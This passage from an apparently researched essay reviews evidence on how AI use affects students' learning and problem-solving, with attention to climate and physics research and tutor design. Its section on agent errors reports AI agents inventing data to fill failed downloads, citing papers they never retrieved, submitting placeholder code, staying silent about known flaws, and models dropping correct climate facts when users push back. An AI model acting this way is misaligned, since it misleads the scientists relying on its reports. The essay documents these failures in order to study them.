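Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have reported much larger benefits than any of these experiments suggest. One of the most positive, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, appeared in a Springer Nature journal in May 2025. It covered 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st.

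The journal has since retracted Wang and Fan's 2025 study, which claimed that ChatGPT boosts learning. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* dates the notice to April 22, 2026. According to the notice as quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, the editor cited discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, and the authors had not responded. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* alleges that the pair made many mistakes copying data from the original studies.

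The retraction does not discredit the other meta-analyses. One of them covers 69 studies and reports an average benefit of 0.7 standard deviations, but Yan and colleagues objected that many of those studies probably measured how students performed with AI help. The Turkish experiment shows how much difference this can make. A reviewer who used the practice marks as the outcome would record a benefit of about 0.48 standard deviations for the plain chatbot and about 1.26 for the guided tutor. With the exam marks, the effects would be −0.19 and −0.01.

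A fairer average would include only randomised experiments with unassisted tests. Contractor and Reyes assembled 13 of these, covering mathematics, programming, languages, economics, medicine, science and engineering. The average benefit was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of Wang and Fan's figure and a quarter of the other average. This fits Yan and colleagues' argument, but the tests may not explain all of the difference, because the smaller collection also differs in other ways, such as its subjects and its stricter designs.

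The average of 0.18 is also hard to apply to any particular student. It combines plain chatbots with teacher-supervised tutors, and the results range from the loss in Turkey to gains of more than 0.4. If one group gets step-by-step solutions from an AI and the other gets nothing, the experiment may mostly measure the benefit of worked examples, which help without AI. The design of *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), a study of second-semester physics students in Göttingen, can separate the effect of AI from that of worked examples. In its lessons on Gauss's law, one group had AI-supported worked examples, another had ordinary ones, and a third served as a control.

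### Why the results differ

The main studies compare as follows. Negative effects mean that the AI group did worse once it had to work alone.

| Study | Participants | Task and AI tool | Comparison group | Unassisted test | Effect (standard deviations) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students in three groups | Maths practice, GPT-4 | Textbooks and notes | Exam in the same session | −0.19 | One school, immediate test |
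| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Same | Maths practice, GPT-4 with hints | Same | Same | −0.01 | Same |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Learning a code library, GPT-4o | No AI | Quiz straight afterwards | −0.74 | Small sample, instruction to hurry |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults after exclusions | Fractions, GPT-5 | No AI | Three problems straight afterwards | −0.20 | Minutes of use, nothing at stake |
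| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults after exclusions | Reading, GPT-5 | No AI | Three questions straight afterwards | −0.42 | Same |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 people, 18 in the last session | Essays, ChatGPT | No ChatGPT | Writing without AI in the last session | Not comparable | Very small, disputed analysis |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | Studying a topic and writing an essay, mostly GPT-4o | Web without AI | Test a week later | +0.27 | Wide margin of error, fixed study time |
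| Franco and colleagues | 572 students | Studying a new topic with AI | Web without AI | Exam without AI | No overall effect | Short laboratory study |

The results probably disagree partly because the AI took over different work. In the experiments with maths, fractions and code, it could do exactly the tasks students were later tested on. At Middlebury, the AI took over some of the writing, but the tests measured knowledge of a subject. Students who were allowed AI spent a smaller share of their time on writing and a larger share on reading and searching, so they may have studied the subject more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a week later those students also wrote in a clearer style without AI.

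A problem set in physics or climate science is more like the Turkish maths practice than the Middlebury essay. In the exercise on the Earth's temperature, for example, a language model can do the whole calculation, and the student would have to do a similar one in an exam.

In the Middlebury experiment, everyone had 35 minutes, and students with AI used about as much of that time as the others, so Contractor and Reyes point out that their result is about learning per minute. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, and someone who learns slightly more per minute but studies for half as long will probably learn less overall.

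In the studies that looked at how people used AI, those who had it do the work generally did worse afterwards than those who asked for explanations or hints. This is only a correlation, for the reason Liu and colleagues' non-users illustrate. The Turkish experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned classes to the plain chatbot or the guided tutor. Changing the instructions given to the same model made a difference of 5 marks out of 100 on the exam.

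Experiments on short-term learning show fairly consistently that when AI can do the practice and people are free to ask it for answers, they tend to do worse on similar problems straight afterwards. In the two largest experiments of this kind, the loss was about 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest but came from minutes or hours of use.

None of these experiments quite measured the problem-solving skill in Boos's warning. The Turkish exam repeated the practice problems with small changes, and Liu and colleagues used fractions, which most adults had learned at school. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, because there is no fixed procedure for finding an error in code. A test of this skill would give students a problem that looks unlike any they had practised and check whether they could set it up.

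### Months and years of use

The experiments above lasted from about 15 minutes to a semester, but a degree takes years. The evidence for longer periods is observational, meaning researchers compared students who chose for themselves whether to use AI.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. Their data covered homework marks and completion times, monthly closed-book exams, and the high-stakes entrance exams for high school and university. In a June 2025 survey asking when they had first used AI, about 80 percent of students reported having already started. For each group of new users, the researchers measured how marks had changed since just before the students started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

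After six months of AI use, homework marks were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but marks in the monthly exams were 20 percent lower. Scores fell by 18 percent on university entrance exams and by 24 percent on high school entrance exams. Those losses took about two years to reach full size, so if this is right, short experiments would not capture most of the damage.

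About 81 percent of the AI users seemed to be having AI do their homework, since they finished faster than the fastest students without AI and still got high marks. The declines in exam results were concentrated among these AI users. Those who spent as long on homework as students without AI had similar exam results to them.

These estimates call for caution because they assume that, without AI, users' marks would have changed in the same way as non-users' marks. That would be false if, for example, students turned to AI when they were losing interest in school. The estimates also rely on students' reports of when they started using AI, although teachers asked them to check when they had registered for each tool.

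The losses are also extremely large. Twenty percent of the average mark is 1.4 standard deviations here, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks over seven to nine subjects raises this figure by making students look more alike, and that the loss is about half as large within a single subject. Even 0.7 standard deviations is several times the effect of most educational programmes. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised educational trials in which the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

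FutureEd, an education policy think tank, describes a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues on students who used ALEKS, an online maths program. Students can easily paste the program's word problems into a chatbot, but not its graphing problems. After ChatGPT's release, students answered more word problems correctly when unsupervised and fewer correctly in supervised exams. Their graphing scores did not fall. The pandemic, weaker schooling or distraction by phones should have affected both kinds of problem, so AI is the most natural explanation, though the researchers could not see which students used it.

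Together, these two studies make it more likely that the short-term losses persist and add up in ordinary use. They do not show whether students who fall behind catch up once a course requires them to work alone, or whether they used the time they saved to learn something else. Both studies concern teenagers or mathematics courses, so their findings may not apply to graduate students in atmospheric science, who have chosen their subject and have more reason to want to understand it.

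### Whether the results apply to newer models

The Turkish students used GPT-4 in 2023, when it got about half of their problems wrong. Bastani and colleagues also estimated the chatbot's effects on problems that it always answered correctly. On those problems, the plain chatbot raised practice marks by 36 out of 100, about as much as the guided tutor did. The estimated loss on matching exam problems was 3.5 marks, with a margin of error that includes no loss. This suggests that a more accurate chatbot would have made students' practice look far better without clearly helping them learn more.

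Liu and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence on whether wrong answers cause the effect, because their version of GPT-5 had the correct solutions in advance. It was in effect always right on the fractions and reading questions, yet people still did worse afterwards. The effect therefore does not depend on wrong answers, and greater accuracy should not be expected to remove it.

Newer models may also explain things better, which could help students who ask for explanations, but research so far shows little sign of this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT 3.5 and those that used version 4, and suggests that coursework rarely needed the extra ability. In Strömberg and colleagues' data, the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about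 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025, while the available models were improving rapidly. The researchers attribute this to students or teachers adapting.

The larger change is that students can now hand over more work at once. Most of the tools in these experiments were chat windows that helped with one problem or one short program at a time, and people had to describe what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin noticed participants rereading the instructions and rewriting their questions, and they suspect this effort taught the participants something. An AI agent that carries out a whole analysis from a one-line request removes most of that effort too, so they expect a greater loss of knowledge.

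## Whether scientists will still need to solve problems themselves

Science may lose little if AI agents can do the work that students are no longer learning to do. Boos's warning rests partly on the claim that science still needs people who can solve problems themselves. Whether it does depends on how well agents do research and what they leave for people to do.

### What AI agents do in climate research

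Speakers at the September event that Columbia Climate School describes gave examples of AI agents finishing months of work in days or hours. Stephan Hoyer, a computational scientist at Periodic Labs, wanted to add a new way of calculating how the wind carries things along to his team's atmospheric model. He guessed that a doctoral intern might manage it in three months, with some risk of failure. Claude did it in a couple of hours one Sunday afternoon, with very little supervision. Ignacio Lopez Gomez of Google Research described a forecasting system for California that his team developed with agents in one to two months. It outperforms the state's operational forecasts.

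The most thoroughly checked example is FESOM2, a model of the world's ocean and sea ice with about 74,000 lines of code. In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) describe using the coding agent Claude Code to translate it from an older programming language into one that runs on graphics chips. This took weeks, whereas such translations have usually taken specialists years. Over five simulated years, sea surface temperatures in the first translated version differed from the original's by only 0.006°C on average. On the most detailed grids, the final version ran 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on a graphics-chip machine than on a conventional one.

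Other agents carry out whole studies. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a question in plain English, searches 6,581 climate papers, downloads output from climate models, and writes and runs the analysis. Other language models criticise the method, and the agent revises it. One question was whether a slowdown of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north would protect north-west Europe from winter warming. The agent compared 15 climate models with past data and kept three. One showed strong protection, one showed almost none, and in the third Europe warmed faster than the world average. The average protection was 0.12°C, too small to distinguish from zero, while the region's winters warmed by 3.9°C under very high emissions. A doctoral student could easily spend months on a question like this.

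AI has gone further still in pure mathematics, where it has solved problems that people had failed to solve for 50 years. It is no longer reasonable to assume that AI can't do the difficult parts of research.

### Errors that look like results

Agents also make mistakes that are hard to see. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. It produced a polished figure with values within a few percent of the correct ones, but it had left out the correction for grid boxes that are only partly land, and nothing in the output showed the omission. On seven such tasks, language models got about 5 percent right at the first attempt when they wrote their own code, compared with 82 percent when they could use only tools that experts had validated. The marking was very strict, so some failures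 were near misses, and the estimate of the effect's size comes from a single study.

A simpler mistake of this kind is to average over a latitude–longitude grid without allowing for the boxes getting smaller towards the poles. Suppose that the temperature falls from 30°C at the equator to −15°C at the poles according to this formula:

T = 30 − 45 sin²(latitude)

The true global average is 15°C, because sin²(latitude) averages 1/3 over the area of a sphere. A plain average over the grid gives every latitude equal weight, so sin²(latitude) averages 1/2 and the result is 7.5°C. Anyone who has done the energy-balance exercise knows that the Earth averages about 15°C and would notice the error. But suppose the agent instead calculates future warming, which rises in the same pattern from 2°C at the equator to 5°C at the poles. The correct average is 3°C and the unweighted one is 3.5°C. Both are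 believable, so the only way to find the mistake is to examine the method.

Kuznetsov and colleagues, who build agents at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, list similar errors from their own systems. One agent measured climate change by subtracting a reanalysis of the past from a climate model's projection of the future. If the model runs 1°C too warm, this overstates the warming by 1°C. The standard method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past, so the error cancels. During development, agents also used random numbers to fill gaps left by failed downloads, and cited papers that did not appear in anything they had retrieved.

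The ocean translation nearly went wrong in the same way. The agent set one stabilising constant to 0.000000001 instead of 0.1. Quick tests looked normal, and the simulated Arctic became unstable only after about 110 days at the longer time step used for real runs. A comment in the code stated the wrong value, and nobody compared it with the code for several working sessions.

Researchers in other fields report the same pattern. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) found that when AI agents failed at astrophysics tasks, they usually did so by producing confident, incorrect results, and that they never mentioned known problems with their output unprompted. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) adds that an agent asked to implement a published model tends to copy the publication's mistakes. Tandon lists overreliance on unverified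 results among the risks of AI in climate science.

### The case for people who can check

Michael Brenner, a Harvard professor who also works with Google, thinks such risks make human training more important. In October 2026 he said that universities have to be "arbiters of truth" and that machines cannot be (Boles, 2026, *‘I don’t know if this is going to turn out well.’*). His example was an AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Brenner had worked on the problem as a graduate student, and he set aside his other work to check the proof. After five days he was sure it was progress but not quite convinced it was correct.

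This argument is hard to make in mathematics, because a program can check a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Climate research has no equivalent. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that a physics analysis can be judged correct only with some probability, by the standards of its field, and often only in hindsight. Comparing a climate projection with what actually happened takes decades. The paper also warns that checking an agent's complex analysis can be as hard as writing one.

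Brenner also argues that universities need more graduate students, since AI should make each of them more effective. But if one student with AI agents can do the work of five, a university could either get five times as much research or hire a fifth as many students.

Choosing a research question may be harder to automate than answering it. Hoyer told the Columbia audience that AI companies get their best training data from tasks with answers that a computer can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. A research programme that lasts several years offers no such check. The monsoon project depended on choices about what to predict, such as defining onset by rain on farmers' fields instead of by winds, which the models predicted better. But Hoyer was describing how companies train AI today, and they may find ways to train it on vaguer goals.

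Students also have a reason to learn physics apart from its usefulness. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) argues that people start a doctorate because they want to understand the world with their own minds, which an AI cannot do for them. On this view, losing problem-solving skills would matter to students even if science did well without those skills.

### The case for directing AI

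Other physicists welcome the change. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that the time particle physics students spend programming distracts them from becoming physicists. If agents did the programming, students could concentrate on physical intuition, asking good questions and judging whether to trust a result. The history of forecasting supports this. Forecasters no longer solve the equations of the atmosphere by hand, and forecasts are far better than when people tried to.

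The same paper says that students must still understand their analysis code and be able to check an agent's contributions. Both sides therefore want scientists who can judge results, but disagree about whether students can learn to do that without doing the work themselves.

*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, gives a reason to think scientists will still need to solve problems themselves. Its example is difference-in-differences, the method of comparing changes in two groups that the study of Chinese pupils used. The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the treatment being studied. Unlike a student who has only learned which command to run, one who has worked through a case by hand and understands that assumption can see when an agent misapplies the method.

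This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on an experiment. The closest experimental evidence comes from the programmers learning Trio. Those who fixed their own errors did well on the quiz, even when they asked the AI about concepts. Students may be able to hand much of the routine work to AI, as long as they fix what goes wrong themselves.

A harder problem for this view is who will give students that practice. Doctoral students have traditionally learned by doing tasks that their supervisors needed done. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) describes these tasks as both producing research and training the researcher. An agent can do the research without training the student. In Hoyer's example, a supervisor can now choose between two hours with Claude and three uncertain months with an intern. Claude is the sensible choice for the project, but the intern then never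 learns how to do the work.

*Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) says that astrophysicists have no incentive to invest time in novice students. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that, without guidance from their institution, copying AI output is the rational strategy for a doctoral student short of time and money. Douglas Scott, an astronomer at the University of British Columbia, gives the opposite advice in *The AI crisis for teaching* (2026), where he writes that students should be training their own neural networks, meaning their brains.

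### Whether AI could do the checking

Lopez Gomez argued at Columbia that the case for human checkers weakens if AI can also check results. Agents can write tests as easily as they write code, so scientists no longer have the excuse that testing is too much work.

The ocean translation shows how well this can work. The agent built most of the testing tools, which compared each translated piece with the original as the model ran. But the experts chose what to compare and how closely it had to match, and they recognised subtle physical errors where the tests had shown only a mismatch. The team also had a correct model to compare with, which is not available for a climate projection.

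AI reviewers can find the kind of errors of method that a supervisor would hope to catch, even without a right answer to compare with. In another CMIP-Forge study, the agent ranked climate models by how closely the strength of their El Niños over time matched the historical record. An AI reviewer flagged this as unfair because these climate models simulate a possible history, not the actual one, so a good model will have El Niños of the right strength in the wrong years. The agent switched to comparing the overall spread of strengths, and the ranking changed.

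The review process also had failures. Pantiukhin and colleagues report cases of "sycophantic regression", in which deference to feedback makes the work worse. Some objections were never resolved, and the agent sometimes submitted placeholder code for review. Language models also tend to give way when answering users' questions. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a November report from UNESCO and University College London that tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages. The best models answered most climate questions correctly but often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models got 90 percent of neutrally worded questions right. A scientist who doesn't know the answer could therefore talk a model out of the right one.

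AI checks results more accurately when it can see how they were produced. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model looked for problems that researchers had planted in scientific papers. It was right 55 percent of the time when it had only the paper, and 82 percent when it also had the code and a record of how the code ran. In another experiment, a single persuasive agent in a group made the others less accurate and more likely to agree on wrong answers.

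Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 20 percent of errors will together miss 4 percent if their misses are unrelated, but still 20 percent if they miss the same ones. Pantiukhin and colleagues used reviewers from different companies for this reason, but models trained on much of the same text may miss more of the same errors than those companies realise.

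These systems are improving quickly, so a particular error on this list may disappear within a year. AI will probably take over most routine checking, including unit conversions, area weighting and references. People will be needed longest where there is nothing reliable to compare a result with, as in much of climate projection, and where the analysis is sound but answers the wrong question. Science could perhaps manage with fewer people who can judge such cases, but they would need to be very good at it.

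### What earlier automation did to skill

Forecasters had a version of this argument half a century ago. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned that US forecasters could come to work, put the computer's forecast into words and go home without using their own knowledge. He called this "meteorological cancer". Leonard Snellman, who was head of scientific services for the National Weather Service's Western Region, supported computer forecasting but objected to how people used it. He wrote that expecting forecasters to accept the computer's answer every day and then perform well in a crisis was like sending an athlete into a big game without practice.

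He admitted that his evidence of decline was thin. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse over six years, and forecasters' growing reluctance to depart from the computer's forecasts may have been the reason. The Chicago forecasts then improved for two years, perhaps because the computer's forecasts had improved.

From December 1975, Snellman's region scored each office's rain forecasts against the computer's and sent every office a weekly ranking. The forecasters' lead over the computer had been shrinking, but it grew that winter, and they issued the best rain probabilities in the region's history. In a related comparison at airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28 percent of cases of cloud below 1,000 feet, while the computer predicted 11 percent. Snellman had no comparison group, and one winter is a short test. But the rankings could hardly have restored a lost skill within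 months, so the forecasters had probably kept the skill but stopped using it.

In the long run, computers improved at forecasting the weather faster than people could, and forecasters found it harder to add anything to routine forecasts. By 2026 an AI model was beating the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts. Forecasting has therefore been able to give up some human skill while still getting better. But forecasters, unlike climate modellers, found out each day whether the person or the computer had been right.

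A more recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the fall.

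A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
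| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change from the first period to the last in either group. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unassisted results fell. The doctors may therefore recover once they stop using AI, much as Snellman's forecasters did.

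The Norwegian result for less experienced doctors is weaker than it looks. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Their first-period and last-period examinations were also about a year and a half apart on average. Doctors at that stage normally improve with practice, so the AI could have slowed their learning without making them worse than when they started.

People usually answer fears about tools by pointing to calculators, and the research on calculators is mostly reassuring. A 1986 meta-analysis by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils often improved. A 2003 meta-analysis by Aimee Ellington also found that calculators did not hinder mathematical skills. Tools therefore do not always destroy the skills they replace.

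The comparison has limits. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that a calculator automates a narrow procedure, whereas a language model takes over the thinking that gives the procedure its purpose. In the energy-balance exercise, a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the geometry to the student. Hembree and Dessart also found one exception in fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. These pupils were still learning the arithmetic that the calculator did for them.

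### Losing a skill and never forming it

Most of the reassuring evidence concerns people who already had the skill. Snellman's forecasters had learned to forecast before they began relying on the computer, so they could go back to doing it themselves when their managers gave them a reason. A student who has handed every analysis to an agent can't do the same, because they never learned the skill.

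Snellman's paper gives an early sign of this second problem. He quotes a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist who had helped develop computer forecasting. Forecasters used to discuss the weather map together every day, but the practice had ended as computers arrived and forecasters had less time. New forecasters still learned the theory in training, but Sawyer wondered whether they gained the same insight into how the atmosphere works.

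Pierre Gentine, who directs a climate and AI research centre at Columbia, expressed almost the same worry in 2026. He said scientists get their intuition from having "got our hands dirty", and he fears that younger scientists who use AI agents for everything will not develop it. Neither man had data, though the experiments on students give their worry some support. Nobody has followed scientists who trained with agents from the start.

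People's present success with agents is little evidence of whether scientists will still need to solve problems themselves. The experts who directed the ocean translation knew the model well, and one of them had tried to translate it before. That attempt failed because small "improvements" to the code gave plausible but wrong results, so the team forbade any such changes the second time. If universities stop producing people with that kind of experience, the shortage may not show for 20 or 30 years, because scientists who trained without agents will still be there to check the work.

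## Ways of teaching with AI that protect problem-solving

Students who will have to check an AI agent's analysis need to do some of the work themselves while they are learning. Some teachers try to ensure this by changing how the AI responds or when students can use it. Others put no limits on the AI and instead change what they give marks for.

### The Harvard physics tutor

Gregory Kestin, who teaches physics to life-science students at Harvard, built a guided tutor called PS2 Pal soon after ChatGPT appeared. He, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested it on 194 students in the autumn of 2023 and published the study in 2025. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the trial covered two lessons in consecutive weeks. One group went to class while the other worked with the tutor at home, and the next week they swapped. Each student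 learned one topic each way, so the result does not depend on one group being more able than the other.

The ordinary class was a strong competitor. Students worked on problems together while the lecturer gave feedback, and explanations came only after they had tried. Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and the feedback notes he planned to use in class, along with all the correct solutions. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes its main instructions:

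- Keep each reply to a few sentences.
- Give away one step at a time, and never the full solution in a single message.
- Encourage students to think and try the problem before revealing the answer.

Students took a short test before and after each lesson. On the second test, they averaged 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. In the preliminary analysis, the gain with the tutor was about double the gain in class, which implies that students started at about 2.8. With the tutor, they also spent less time on the lesson and reported feeling more engaged.

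This is good evidence that a guided tutor can introduce a new topic well. It is weaker evidence about problem-solving skill, because students took the tests straight after the lessons and the trial covered only surface tension and fluid flow. Harvard students are also unusually well prepared. Staff supervised the tutor sessions over Zoom, so students could not easily stop working or ask another chatbot for the answer. Part of the gain may also have come from students setting their own pace at home rather than from the AI's hints.

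Kestin sees the tutor as preparation for class, not a replacement for it. When he tried it as a homework assistant, he saw promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones. Two years after the trial, researchers were still studying whether students retain what they learn from such tutors, according to Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025).

### Trials that repeat or contradict it

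The guided tutor in the Turkish trial worked much the same way but did not raise exam marks. Larger trials since then have had mixed results, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether students use the tutor.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in daily remedial maths sessions practised on Khan Academy, a free learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo set to coach rather than give answers. Their maths scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy practice achieves without AI. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

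AI tutors did better where someone made sure that students used them. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in a Google trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini's Guided Learning feature into half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that 165 pupils in five British schools learned at least as much from a Google model as from human tutors, although a human tutor checked every message before the model's pupils saw it. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. The study excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching browser tabs, so the result applies to people who were trying to learn.

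The strongest evidence for university courses comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Their trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and included about 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, forecasting and simulation. The researchers helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought their own students needed, such as coaches that ask questions, exam practice, or simulated clients for students to interview. They randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term, then compared how each class's scores on exams without AI had changed from earlier years.

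Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors who had built a tool may also have taught with more enthusiasm that term, although student engagement and satisfaction did not measurably change. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish trial, which found harm from AI.

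Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. Li and colleagues think this helped, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked. One instructor rewrote the AI's instructions several times and still could not stop it from answering the discussion questions.

### Trying the problem before getting help

Most tutors wait for students to ask for help, so a student can ask before thinking or never ask at all. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested a tutor that gave no help until the student had submitted an answer, then stepped in without being asked.

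They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for fencing a rectangular field beside a river. Participants then practised on three variations. In one, a play yard takes 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a standard explanation
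- the same, plus an AI's explanation of their particular mistake
- a conversation in which the AI withheld the answer and asked questions that led towards it

People in the fourth group corrected 64 percent of their errors during the conversation. On later questions like the ones they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read either kind of explanation. The AI's tailored explanations had no measurable benefit over the standard ones. This is inconvenient for developers, because a chatbot that explains mistakes is much easier to build than one that asks good questions.

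The researchers had predicted that the questioning would not be worth the time, so they were not looking for this result. But the questioning took nearly twice as long, and some of the benefit may come from the extra practice. The test also took place in the same session.

*Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* (Wang, Arens and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry tutor called STEPS that helps students plan how to solve a problem without giving them the solution. Planning is close to the skill Boos warns AI could erode. But students who always have a tutor to prompt them may not learn to start a plan alone, so the prompts have to stop at some point.

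### Finding errors in AI answers

If scientists will spend more time checking AI's work, students could practise by grading it. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) reports a trial of this with 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of the six homework assignments had three ordinary exercises and a much harder fourth one. About half the students solved the fourth themselves, while the rest gave it to ChatGPT, graded the answer and explained what was wrong with it. The groups swapped halfway through the semester.

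Students earned higher homework marks when they graded ChatGPT, but the groups did about equally well on the midterm, the final exam and the exam problems that used the same ideas as the fourth exercises. Finding errors therefore did no visible harm, but these results don't show that it can replace solving, because the fourth exercise was worth only 10 points out of 100 and everyone solved the other three.

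The researchers had also picked problems that GPT-4o consistently got wrong, so students could expect to find an error. A scientist reading an agent's output doesn't know whether it contains one. A better exercise would mix correct and incorrect solutions and deduct marks for reporting errors that aren't there. With newer models, instructors will often have to plant the errors themselves.

Another approach is to have students look for errors before seeing the AI's suggestions. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, asked 97 graduate students in an online data science course to write hints to help someone fix a faulty program. Some worked alone, some could see an AI's hint at any time, and some wrote their own hint before seeing the AI's and revising. This last group wrote the best hints and identified more mistakes than the students who worked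 alone. But they revised with the AI's hint in front of them, so these results measure what they could do with help. The three groups did about equally well on the end-of-course test.

### Staged access on a climate assignment

With staged access, students may use AI freely only after they have shown that they can do the basic method without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test, a maths trial in which students practised until they got three answers in a row right. That rule alone did not improve scores on a delayed test. Results were more encouraging when students also had AI help, but the gains were only marginally significant and came mostly on material they had practised. These students had the AI during practice, so the trial did not test withholding it until later.

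The approach is still easy to apply to climate science. Suppose that an instructor asks how quickly the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled overnight. The basic method is a heat budget for the top 50 metres of the ocean:

C × (rate of warming) = F − λT

F is the extra heat that the added carbon dioxide traps, about 3.7 watts per square metre. T is the warming so far. λ is the extra heat the planet loses per degree of warming, here 1.2 watts per square metre. C is the heat needed to warm a one-metre-square column of this water by 1°C, about 2.0 × 10⁸ joules.

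Warming stops when the extra heat lost equals the extra heat trapped, at T = 3.7/1.2 ≈ 3.1°C. The time it takes is set by C/λ, which is about 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or 5.4 years. After that long, the Earth has completed about 63 percent of the warming. (The deep ocean would slow it further.)

The assignment could run in four stages:

| Stage | What the student does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attempt | Writes the heat budget and estimates the final warming and the time | Nothing |
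| 2. Correction | Fixes any mistakes and explains them | Asks questions about the student's own attempt |
| 3. Unassisted check | Says what changes if the layer is 100 metres deep (the same final warming, in twice the time) | Nothing |
| 4. Free use | Has an agent add a deep ocean to the calculation, then checks its program | Writes and runs the code |

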